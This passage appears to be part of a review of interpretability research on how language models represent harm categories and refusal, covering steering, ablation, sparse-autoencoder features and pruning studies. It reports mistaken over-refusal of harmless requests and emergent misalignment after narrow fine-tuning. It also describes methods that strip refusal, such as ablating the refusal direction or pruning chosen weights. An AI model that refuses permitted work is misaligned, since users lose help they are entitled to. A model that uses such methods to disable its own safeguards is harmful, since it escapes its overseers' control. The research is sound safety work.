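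One remedy is to give each category its own matched harmless prompts. For example, Park and colleagues paired a request about growing cannabis in a hidden indoor operation with the same request about heirloom tomatoes. The directions for two categories then no longer contain the same $-h$, so unrelated categories should have a cosine near 0. Matching also cancels out the subject, so the malware direction represents what makes a malware request harmful rather than what makes it about software.

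Another check is to compare two categories directly, without any harmless prompts. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) did this for harmful requests and questions about the model itself, and a linear classifier separated the two perfectly. In the toy example from the first section, subtracting the hate-speech average from the malware average gives (2, −2, 0). Malware has a reading of 4 along this vector, hate speech −4 and the harmless average 0, so the harmless prompts didn't create the difference. But this check shows only that two categories are distinct, not that they overlap little, because two categories whose directions have a cosine of 0.9 might also be perfectly separable.

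### Correct and mistaken refusals

A model that refuses harmful requests often refuses some harmless ones too, such as a request to label the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared the directions for these two kinds of refusal across tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and picking out keywords, and calculated how much of the set of task directions for each kind a single direction could capture.

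| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Refusals of harmful requests look much the same whatever the task. In Llama, mistaken refusals depend far more on the task, and their activations vary along more dimensions. For instance, a mistaken refusal to translate lies close to successful translations rather than in a separate region for refusals. The difference between the two kinds of refusal is small in the other two models, so it may be largely specific to Llama.

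The overall directions for correct and mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. Both directions were calculated by subtracting the average for harmless prompts that the model answered. This shared baseline probably raised the similarity, so the two kinds of refusal may differ more than these figures suggest.

The representations of harmful refusals and mistaken refusals overlap enough to affect behaviour. When Maskey and colleagues ablated the direction for refusing harmful requests in Llama, refusals of those requests fell from 65% to 20%, and mistaken refusals fell from 55% to 25%. A more precise method, which steers differently for each task, eliminated the mistaken refusals but still reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 30%.

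These results fit the shared-gate hypothesis that a model combines different harm signals into one decision to refuse. The evidence is only indirect, because the study varied the task and not the kind of harm. Malware and hate speech could have quite different refusal directions, each the same across tasks.

### Where harm and refusal are read

The cosine of 0.16 cited in the first section for GPT-OSS is between a harm direction taken from the instruction and a refusal direction taken from later in the text. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also reports a cosine of 0.977 for the same model when both directions come from the instruction, but notes that this is close to a tautology because the two directions come from overlapping sets of prompts. In the model's written reasoning, where the two are less entangled, the cosine is 0.49. Harm and refusal can therefore appear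 nearly perpendicular or nearly identical in the same model, depending on where the directions are taken.

The position also changes what counts as a large cosine. The paper estimates that just before the model begins its answer, activations effectively vary along only 9 to 15 dimensions in four models, although each activation is a list of thousands of numbers. By the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule from the previous section, random directions in 15 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.26, compared with 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. In the paper's simulations for three of the models, the top 5% of chance cosines started between 0.41 and 0.51, so a cosine of 0.3 between two refusal directions at this position could easily be chance.

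Besides comparing cosines, the paper tests which signals refusal depends on, using pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements, such as embezzling an employer's funds and managing them honestly. It copies the activation from one request into the other, but only along a chosen number of directions that represent moral content. It then measures how far the model's readings for refusal and for moral judgement move, as a fraction of how far they move when the whole activation is copied.

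In OLMo-3, copying 16 directions instead of one raised the effect on moral judgement from 5% to 66%. The effect on refusal stopped growing at 27%, with three directions, which is about what a single harm direction produced by itself. In Llama, the same kind of experiment moved refusal by 85% and moral judgement by 79%, so refusal in Llama seems to draw on much more than a harm signal. The OLMo result may not carry over to its actual refusals, because the measure is an internal reading and OLMo rarely refuses anything in these tests, even at the highest severity.

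The direction that captured the most variation between OLMo's paired requests had almost no effect when copied alone, moving refusal by 3% and judgement by 5%. A direction can account for most of the difference between two sets of activations without being the one the model uses. This may also be true of the dominant direction that Shah and colleagues found.

### What probes detect besides harm

A probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may be relying on differences other than harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that the prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, all end in a full stop, while the harmless Alpaca prompts almost never do. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time.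 Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before measuring anything, but differences in phrasing are harder to remove.

*False Sense of Security* tests how much phrasing matters.

This 2025 paper starts with probes that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. It then replaces the harmful content of the prompts with innocent content while keeping the structure of each request. In one set of results, accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 18% and 37%. The probes still flagged most of the innocent versions as malicious because they had learned instruction patterns and trigger words.

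High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a notion of harm. Even a network with random weights gives each token its own vector, so a probe could separate its activations for prompts about bombs from those for prompts about recipes. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model helps test for this. If the probe does almost as well there, its accuracy mostly reflects how different the two datasets are. The cosines between such probes may then reflect similar wording in the datasets rather than similarities in how the model represents the harms.

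A harm direction also depends on which tokens it is computed from. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the largest value of each activation dimension across all the tokens of a prompt, and another from the last token alone. In four small chat models, the two directions were about 73° apart, a cosine of roughly 0.3. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, and removing the last-token direction barely affected detection by the other method. The direction also varies by layer. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), self-harm directions have cosines of 0.76 to 0.92 between neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between early and late layers. Comparing a malware direction from one study with a hate-speech direction from another is therefore close to meaningless unless both studies used the same model, layer and tokens.

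Some conclusions hold despite these problems. Llorente-Saguer also tested copies of the models in which other people had removed the refusal direction. As the shared-gate hypothesis predicts, harm was as easy to detect in these copies as in the originals. The scores differed by at most 0.003 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Similar geometry, different behaviour

Even a well-measured cosine between two directions describes only how activations are arranged at one point in the model. It doesn't show whether the model uses either direction or what later layers do with them. Perpendicular refusal directions can still affect one another, so Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter test of independence, in which removing either direction must leave the other's presence unchanged throughout the network.

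The clearest example comes from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, which measures the cosine between the directions for refusal and moral judgement just before the model answers. The cosine is 0.10 in OLMo and 0.08 in Llama, both well within the range of chance. The spillover showed up only when refusal was removed, and it was much larger in Llama. Llama's accuracy on moral questions fell from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%. OLMo's accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%.

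## Experiments that add or remove one category's direction

Changing a model's activations along a direction can show whether the model uses that direction, which a cosine can't. If all harm categories share one control for refusal, editing the hate-speech direction should also change refusals of malware requests. If each category has its own control, the edit should mostly affect refusals of hate-speech requests.

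### The single refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusals in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Research on this question started from that finding. Khindkar and Povarova sum up the picture it suggested as "one direction, one mechanism".

The experiment pooled harmful requests from four datasets before computing the direction, so anything specific to malware or hate speech would mostly have averaged out. It showed that refusals share something important, but not whether they also have parts that differ by category.

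Wollschläger and colleagues searched directly for directions that control refusal, instead of averaging activations. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that each controlled refusal, as did mixtures of them. They also found several directions that passed their stricter test of independence, and removing several of these together had more effect than removing one. Refusal therefore seems to involve more than one mechanism. But they optimised all the directions on the same target answers, and nothing links any of them to a particular kind of harm.

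### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues did compute a separate direction for each kind of refusal. Their eleven directions formed two groups. One contained refusals on grounds of safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other contained four kinds of request that a model can't properly fulfil:

- incomplete requests
- questions with no definite answer
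- requests for something the model can't do, such as transcribing audio
- "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person, such as "Why did you hit me?"

In Gemma, the hate-speech and crime directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while the directions for general safety and incomplete requests had one of 0.13. Directions computed from different samples of the same category typically had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling error doesn't explain the low values. The harmless prompts that most of the directions share may have inflated the high values.

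Joad and colleagues then added each direction to Gemma's activations while it responded to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. When any of the eleven directions was added at high strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. These similar rates aren't very informative, because differences between directions can't show up when the model refuses nearly everything.

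Smaller pushes are more revealing. The safety directions needed a weaker push than the others, but the resulting trade-offs between refusing harmful and harmless prompts were similar:

| Direction added to Gemma | Strength of push | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Humanizing requests | 60 | 100% | 66% |
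| Requests the model can't fulfil | 60 | 95% | 69% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 60 | 98% | 71% |

We would expect this if all the directions affected the same mechanism by different amounts. But the results pool all the harmful prompts, so they don't show whether the hate-speech direction raises refusals of hate speech before it raises other refusals.

The directions did change how the model refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model steered along the humanizing direction replied that it was an AI and could not steal. The direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it didn't understand. The hate-speech direction produced a moral objection.

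These differences might reflect the subjects of the prompts rather than the reasons for refusing. Joad and colleagues tested this by rewriting the prompts behind a direction, keeping their subjects but changing the kind of refusal they invited. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction made Gemma cite its own limitations in 26 of 50 answers, up from 6. Four of the six kinds of rewriting had some of the intended effect, and the other two had none. The directions therefore seem to carry the reason for a refusal as well as its subject. The rewritings don't show what separates two kinds of harm, such as hate speech and crime.

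### Removing the directions

Removing a direction gave less uniform results than adding one. Joad and colleagues removed a single safety direction from Gemma, then tested the model on requests of each kind that it had refused.

| Kind of request | Still refused after removal |
|---|---|
| Hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics | 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 6% |
| Incomplete requests | 34% |
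| The other three kinds of request the model can't fulfil | 45% each |

Llama and Qwen showed a broadly similar pattern, still refusing between 11% and 49% of the requests in each of the four non-safety categories. The researchers had chosen the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour, so these figures aren't true before-and-after comparisons. Joad and colleagues conclude that non-safety refusals depend partly on components outside the safety direction.

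The 34% to 45% may overstate how much refusal survived, because WildGuard, the classifier that scored the answers, sometimes counts a request for more information as a refusal in cases where human judges disagree. A model with no refusal mechanism would still have to request the missing part of an incomplete prompt.

The safety direction affected several harm categories, but directions computed from a single category often had very little effect. Joad and colleagues removed each direction and counted how many prompts of all eleven kinds the model stopped refusing.

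| Source of the direction | Refusals ended in Gemma | Refusals ended in Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.4% | 6.5% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Help with crimes | 14.1% | 48.3% |
| All eleven kinds mixed, average of five random draws | 45.8% | 35.0% |

The hate-speech result is hard to explain by overlapping directions alone. The hate-speech and crime directions have a cosine of 0.92, so removing the hate-speech direction should take away the whole reading along it and about 84% of the reading along the crime direction. Yet Gemma stopped refusing only one of 227 prompts. Adding the hate-speech direction is enough to make Gemma refuse, but other components must be able to sustain refusal without it.

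Joad and colleagues take the mixed direction's success as evidence that different refusals share a common core. The evidence is clearer in Gemma than in Qwen, where the crime direction alone ended more refusals than the average mixed direction. The paper's summary gives higher figures for mixed directions, 81% for Gemma and 87% for Qwen, but these match the best result from several methods of building a general-purpose direction, not the result for the average mixed direction.

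The choice of prompts also greatly changes how many refusals a direction's removal ends. In Qwen, the five mixed directions were computed by the same procedure from different random draws of prompts, and removing them ended between 17% and 64% of refusals. In Gemma, the researchers computed two directions from the same dataset, using 32 harmful prompts for each. Removing one ended 76% of refusals, and removing the other ended 2%. An experiment that finds no spillover from one category to another may therefore have used a direction that barely affects refusals in either.

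### Shared and specific features

Researchers can look for a common core by breaking the directions into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as threats or requests for medical advice.

Joad and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features for Gemma. For each of the eleven kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features most characteristic of refused prompts, compared with harmless prompts the model answered. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. Others were specific to one or a few kinds of refusal, such as features for harassment, help with crimes or drawing pictures. Steering with the top ten features from each list produced about the same trade-off between correct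 and mistaken refusals as before, while random features had much weaker effects.

The overlap of almost 90% probably exaggerates how much the refusals share. Most of the lists came from comparisons with the same harmless prompts, so features that are unusual in those prompts could appear in every list. Each list also contains 1,000 features, while a typical activation in one of the dictionaries uses only about 91, so the lower part of each list may consist of features that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The steering result is better evidence for a common core because the steering used only ten features at a time.

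In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested shared and specific features separately. For each of seven harm categories that their models usually refused, they found the 20 features with the greatest estimated effect on refusal. All seven categories shared seven of these features in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B.

Suppressing the common features produced more harmful answers in every category than suppressing the features specific to that category. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone had little effect on refusals. But suppressing the specific features weakened the common ones by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing 100 times as many randomly chosen features weakened them by only 5% and 19%, respectively.

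This is some of the most direct evidence for a shared gate. Features for a particular harm, such as violence or drugs, seem to activate other features that lead to refusal whatever the harm is. The gate could also explain why the harm-specific features had so little effect on Llama's behaviour. If the shared signal is well above the threshold for refusal, the model may still refuse when that signal is halved.

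However, the method may have favoured this result. Yeo and colleagues considered only features whose directions were close to a general refusal direction, in order to exclude irrelevant ones. This would probably also have excluded any feature that controlled refusals of one category through a different mechanism.

The model's activations still contain information about the harm category when the model decides whether to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* uses a linear readout to identify harm categories from the same activation that yields the refusal score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the readout's scores for ten categories ranged from 0.89 for harassment to 0.97 for hate speech. Much of this performance may come from vocabulary, since the average was already 0.90 at the first layer. Even so, a category-specific control could use this information.

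### What remains without general harm

If harm categories share a large common component, an experiment on the hate-speech direction may really be testing general harm. Park and colleagues therefore subtracted the common component before steering. They used three models and 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 categories, with each harmful prompt matched to a harmless one of similar form. Let $v_c$ be the harm direction for category $c$, and let $\hat{v}_g$ be the general harm direction scaled to length one. The category residual is

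$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

In the toy example, the malware direction is (2, 0, 2) and the hate-speech direction is (0, 2, 2). Their average, (1, 1, 2), can serve as the general harm direction. Subtracting this average from each direction leaves a residual of (1, −1, 0) for malware and (−1, 1, 0) for hate speech.

The general direction is the average of the two category directions, so the two residuals sum to zero and are exact opposites. Pushing towards malware therefore also pushes away from hate speech. With 11 categories and residuals of equal length, the average cosine between residuals would be −0.1. Park and colleagues computed their general direction from a separate pooled set of prompts, so their residuals may not sum exactly to zero. We should still expect residuals to point slightly away from each other on average, even if the original directions had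 a lot in common.

Park and colleagues used the residuals in two behavioural tests. In the first, they gave a model a harmless instruction and asked whether the instruction could cause harm. They then added a residual to the activations for the instruction and measured how often the model's answer changed from no to yes. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories, including malware and fraud, had little or none.

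The three models ranked the categories in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between pairs of models (1 means an identical order). For some categories, then, a request looks harmful mostly because of general harm, and the residual mainly represents the subject, while for others the residual itself also represents harm.

The second test measured whether the residuals made the models refuse harmless instructions. The ranking of the residuals varied more between models than in the first test, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. For example, the adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

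Judging a request harmful and refusing it could also come apart within one model:

| Residual added to Qwen | Increase in instructions judged harmful | Harmless instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

Adding the hate residual made Qwen judge most of the harmless instructions as potentially harmful, but it refused almost none of them. The illegal-activity residual changed its judgements much less but caused more refusals. The refusal counts are small because each test used about 100 instructions, and refusals were identified using a list of phrases. Still, sampling error can't explain the gap between the 60.6-point change in judgements and the 1.0% refusal rate. A study that steers along a hate-speech direction could find a strong effect if it measures judgements and a weak one if it measures refusals.

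### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Each residual is perpendicular to general harm, so adding one leaves the general harm reading at that layer unchanged. But Park and colleagues found that activations in later layers usually moved towards general harm. This shift grew with the strength of the addition and was usually largest when the residual was added in the middle and later layers.

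A two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number in an activation measures general harm and the second measures something specific to hate speech. The two directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Now suppose the next layer adds half of the second number to the first:

$$(a,\; b) \;\rightarrow\; (a + 0.5b,\; b)$$

Adding 4 along the hate-speech direction changes a harmless activation from (0, 0) to (0, 4), and the next layer turns this into (2, 4). The general harm reading rises from 0 to 2, even though the added vector had no component along general harm.

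A model that infers general harm from signs of particular harms must contain connections like the one in the example. In such a model, a category residual could be perpendicular to general harm and still be one of its causes.

When Wollschläger and colleagues removed either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. A cosine of 0 between the malware and hate-speech directions would therefore not rule out spillover between them.

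A high cosine between two directions also doesn't guarantee that editing one will affect the behaviour that depends on the other, because later layers might not use the part the directions share.

### Harmful requests and questions about the model

Khindkar and Povarova compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75° apart (a cosine of 0.25). They used a sparse autoencoder to find 250 features associated with each kind of refusal, then removed one set or the other at a middle layer.

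Before the edits, Gemma refused every harmful request and every question about itself in the test set. Removing the harm features lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests to 55%, but it still refused every question about itself. Removing the self-reference features lowered its refusal rate to 35% on questions about itself and 95% on harmful requests. Removing random features made no difference. At first sight, the model seems to control the two kinds of refusal separately.

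The result is weaker for questions about the model. The refusal rates came from phrase matching, which counts both outright refusals and softer ways of avoiding a question. A language-model judge sorted the answers more finely, and it found that most of the lost refusals had become deflections:

| Features removed, and prompts tested | Outright refusals | Deflections | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
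| Harm features, harmful requests | 100% → 70% | 0% → 5% | 0% → 25% |
| Self-reference features, questions about the model | 65% → 40% | 35% → 50% | 0% → 10% |

There were only 20 prompts of each kind, so the 10% in the bottom row is two answers. Removing the self-reference features seems mainly to have changed how Gemma declined to answer.

The selectivity also depended on the layer. When Khindkar and Povarova removed harm features from a late layer, Gemma complied more with both harmful requests and questions about itself. The average increases were 0.75 and 0.65 on a five-point scale, respectively, though both estimates were very uncertain. The harm features in that layer responded to apologies and warnings rather than to dangerous subjects. This is consistent with both kinds of refusal sharing some mechanisms for putting a refusal into words.

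In another experiment, adding a direction changed the wording of Gemma's refusals but mostly didn't change whether it refused. Adding the harm direction while Gemma answered questions about itself raised the frequency of safety-related words and phrases from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced frequencies of 1.1 to 2.2. When asked for its safety guidelines, the steered model refused, saying the information could harm others. Adding the self-reference direction while Gemma responded to harmful requests changed the wording much less.

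### One shared control or separable parts

These results support two explanations. Refusals in different categories may depend on one shared mechanism, with the category directions being different ways of influencing it. Alternatively, each category may have its own mechanism, but the edits are imprecise enough to affect several at once.

The readings are compatible if the model detects harms separately and then combines them. In the earlier example of a shared gate, a malware request scored 6, a hate-speech request scored 4, and the model refused anything above 3. Reducing the malware signal before the gate can stop the model from refusing malware without affecting its refusal of hate speech, while an edit at the gate affects both. A large enough push along any harm signal makes the model refuse everything. The same model could therefore show selective effects in one experiment and broad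 spillover in another.

This combined account fits the results of Yeo and colleagues best, since their category-specific features feed into common ones. It also fits the late-layer leakage that Khindkar and Povarova found. They favour two distinct circuits because the two sets of features mattered at different depths, but two detectors feeding a common final stage could produce the same pattern.

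Models may have a main gate and several weaker routes to refusal. A single gate probably isn't enough, because it doesn't easily explain the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, or why Gemma kept refusing some non-safety requests after losing its safety direction.

The evidence that refusals are controlled separately is weaker for different kinds of harm than for harm versus other reasons for refusing. Khindkar and Povarova compared harmful requests with questions about the model, and the refusals that survived in Joad and colleagues' experiment were mostly for requests the model couldn't fulfil. Within the safety group, removing one direction ended nearly all the refusals. But Siu, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *REPIT*, limited an effect on refusal to one topic and left refusal on other topics largely intact, so harm categories that usually change together may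 still be separable.

A better test would use pushes too small to make the model refuse everything and report refusals for each category separately. If one gate controls all refusals, the categories the model only just refuses should change first, whichever direction the researchers use. If each category has its own control, the category that supplied the direction should change first.

The answer may also depend on how developers train the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* traces OLMo-3's refusal direction back through training. Before the model learned to act as a chat assistant, the equivalent direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final one, although the moral content the paper tracks had already settled. If later training largely creates the refusal mechanism, different training could create several separate mechanisms.

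*Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains models to mark each refusal with a special token for its category. A developer can then block one category's token while the model is running, which gives fairly precise control over which kinds of request the model refuses. Khindkar and Povarova note that later work has found separable category directions inside models trained with such tokens.

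## Experiments that suppress harmful answers in one category

A model that refuses malware requests can usually still write malware once someone gets past the refusal. Most of the experiments in the previous section changed whether models refuse, so they can't show whether writing malware and writing hate speech depend on the same parts of a model. To find out, researchers need to suppress the ability to give harmful answers in one category and then test the others. In the most direct test so far, Orgad and colleagues found that pruning for one category suppressed harmful answers in all the others they tested. Experiments that train a model against one category have had less consistent results, with the suppression spreading to other categories almost completely in some and hardly at all in others.

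### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They collected harmful answers from each model with refusal bypassed, then estimated how much each weight helped to produce them. Let $L$ be the loss on a harmful answer. The score of a weight $W$ is its value times the gradient of the loss:

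$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

Pruning a weight $W$ sets it to zero, a change of $-W$, so the loss changes by about $-I(W)$. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.04, its score $I(W)$ is 0.5 × −0.04 = −0.02, so pruning it would raise the loss by about 0.02 and make the harmful answer less likely. If the gradient were 0.04 instead, pruning it would make the harmful answer more likely. The method therefore prunes the weights whose scores, averaged over 412 harmful requests and their answers, are most negative.

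Engineers usually use this kind of score to shrink networks, and they ignore its sign. But the sign matters here. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights with the most positive scores instead, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 85% to 6%.

Many of the weights behind a harmful answer also matter for ordinary text, since both rely on things like grammar. So the researchers scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions and answers, this time considering only the size of each score, and left those with the largest scores unchanged. They set the remaining weights on the harmful list to zero, roughly 0.0005% of each model's parameters, or about 40,000 of Llama's 8 billion. Accuracy on trivia questions fell only from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model.

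The score approximates the effect of changing one weight slightly, but the experiment removes tens of thousands of weights at once. The score is used to choose which weights to prune, and the evidence comes from how the pruned model behaves.

### From one category to the others

The tests covered malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech. For each pair of categories, Orgad and colleagues excluded prompts that fitted both, using the filtering described in the first section. They bypassed refusal and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with a classifier called StrongREJECT. An answer scores high only if the model complies and gives specific information relevant to the request, so a vague answer scores low even without a refusal.

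In all three models, pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in every other category tested. This held even for pairs with little subject matter in common, such as malware and hate speech, so prompts that mix categories are an unlikely explanation. But the test set has only 150 prompts, or about 30 per category before filtering, which is too few to rank the pairs with much confidence.

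In a talk about the work, Orgad (2026) explained that the researchers could not test every pair because filtering sometimes left too few prompts. The excluded pairs probably overlap most in subject matter, so we would expect them to show the most spillover. Leaving them out therefore shouldn't have exaggerated the result.

Orgad and colleagues also compared the lists of pruned weights using the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 1,000 weights have 200 in common, the index is 200/1,800, or 0.11. The lists for two harm categories consistently overlapped more than a harm category's list did with the list for trivia answers, where the index was almost zero.

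This fits the shared-gradient mechanism, because a weight can appear on two lists only if it ranks as important in the gradients from both categories. But some of the overlap between harm categories could come from format, since harmful answers are often long step-by-step guides and trivia answers are short. Harmless guides with the same layout would be a stricter control than trivia.

### Would pruning other weights do the same?

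Orgad and colleagues tested whether removing any 40,000 weights would make a model worse at giving harmful answers, in which case the spread between categories would be a general effect of pruning. They pruned random weights, taking the same number from each part of the model as in the original set and matching their sizes to that set. Neither harmful answers nor ordinary abilities changed noticeably in any of the three models. The effect therefore depends on which weights are removed, but this is a weak test, since most individual weights in a large model hardly matter.

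A more demanding control kept the highest-ranked weights and pruned the next group. This also reduced harmful answers, but less than pruning the highest-ranked weights did. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models. In Llama, the weights' importance to harmful answers therefore seems to decline gradually down the ranking, without a sharp boundary.

The researchers also applied the whole procedure to trivia answers, to test whether it could isolate any ability they chose. It did not isolate factual knowledge, because as pruning reduced the models' factual accuracy, it also reduced their harmful answers roughly in proportion. Pruning for harm, by contrast, had left most factual knowledge intact.

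This one-way spillover fits the earlier point about concepts of different sizes, since harmful answers depend on facts, but most facts have nothing to do with harm. Removing ordinary knowledge also reduces harmful answers, so a reduction alone isn't enough to identify a harm mechanism.

Orgad and colleagues also found that harmful answers were easier to separate from ordinary abilities in larger Qwen models. They could not separate the two in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They could in a 7-billion-parameter model, but its accuracy fell significantly. The separation was cleanest in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. They suggest that harmful abilities become more unified as models grow, which would make it harder to adjust only one of them.

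### Recognising harm without producing it

Pruning did much less damage to the models' ability to recognise harmful requests and explain what is wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues measured both abilities with refusal bypassed:

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen-14B before | Qwen-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
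| Harmless requests mistaken for harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The researchers' description of recognition as largely preserved is fair for harmful requests. But after pruning, Llama became much more likely to call a harmless request harmful, and the score for Qwen's explanations fell by more than one point.

These figures also depend on bypassing refusal. Without the bypass, the pruned Qwen model refused 91% of the questions that asked only whether a request was harmful, while the original model refused none. The pruned model also refused 99% of requests to explain the harm, compared with 1% for the original. It would therefore be a poor content moderator in ordinary use, even though it keeps most of its ability to recognize and explain harm.

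Abilities are easier to separate in some models than in others. In Qwen-14B, Orgad and colleagues could prune the weights behind recognition without much effect on other abilities. In Llama, recognition, trivia accuracy and coherence all declined together, and the researchers gave up looking for a selective edit.

### Refusals of harmless financial questions

Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning could easily miss damage to a model's performance on harmless subjects closely related to harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues therefore generated ordinary questions about financial advice, a subject where models learn to refuse some requests, such as for help with insider trading.

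| Response to harmless financial questions | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen-14B before | Qwen-14B after | Qwen-32B before | Qwen-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 86.4% | 12.1% | 98.7% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 89.7% |
| Apology | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 45.9% |
| Refusal | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Llama stopped answering most of the questions, while the Qwen models typically apologised and then answered anyway. The answers also became slightly less coherent. Llama's behaviour is a serious drawback for developers. The change in behaviour also suggests that the pruned weights matter for subjects near those the model has learned to refuse, and not only for harmful content.

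### Where the shared weights come from

Orgad and colleagues think that safety training concentrates harmful answers in a small set of weights. They pruned models from before and after this training and recorded the largest reduction in harmful answers they could achieve while losing no more than five percentage points of trivia accuracy. Pruning reduced harmful answers by 92% in the chat version of Llama but by only 48% in the version before chat training. The two versions of Qwen-14B barely differed, at 96% and 94%. The earlier Qwen version already refused or gave warnings in 48% of cases, so its training data probably included safety examples.

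The OLMo-3 models are more informative because their developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful answers achieved with a loss of at most ten points of trivia accuracy. The stronger bypass removes more of the model's ability to refuse, so it better tests whether pruning has affected the ability to produce harmful answers.

| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Refusal bypassed | Refusal bypassed more strongly |
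|---|---|---|
| Initial training on general text | 47% | – |
| Further training on selected text | 55% | – |
| Training on long documents | 78% | – |
| Training on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After training on example answers, pruning seems to work well, but the stronger bypass removes most of the reduction in harmful answers. At this stage of training, pruning mainly makes the model refuse more. After training on preferences, the reduction persists even under the stronger bypass. Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training first adds a refusal gate and later reorganises the weights that produce harmful answers.

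The size of the jump depends on how much accuracy loss is allowed. Ten points is nearly a quarter of these OLMo models' original accuracy. If the limit is a tenth of the original accuracy, the reductions under the stronger bypass are 29%, 37% and 29% for the last three stages, and the jump largely disappears. If the limit is a fifth, the reductions are 40%, 94% and 96%. The stages differ in their data as well as their training method, so it's unclear whether preference training itself causes the change.

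Results from a Mistral model with no explicit safety training support the general idea. Pruning reduced its harmful answers by as much as 90% under the milder bypass, for a loss of up to ten points, but by 40% under the stronger one. In the chat versions of Llama and Qwen, pruning reduced harmful answers by more than 90% under both bypasses. If this account is right, spillover between harm categories is partly a result of safety training.

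### Pruning against emergent misalignment

Shared weights might also explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it give bad answers to unrelated questions. Orgad and colleagues tested this with three sets of examples: bad medical advice, encouragement of dangerous sports and risky financial advice. They trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples from one set and used its answers to 1,000 further questions to find the weights to prune. They then pruned those weights from the original model before giving it the harmful training.

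The pruned models learned to give the narrow kind of bad advice about as well as unpruned ones, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. In most cases, pruning with one set of examples worked about as well when the harmful training used a different set. Random pruning had no such effect. This is good evidence that the three kinds of bad advice share something that helps them spread to other subjects. However, all three are irresponsible answers to innocent questions, so they may be more alike than malware and hate speech are.

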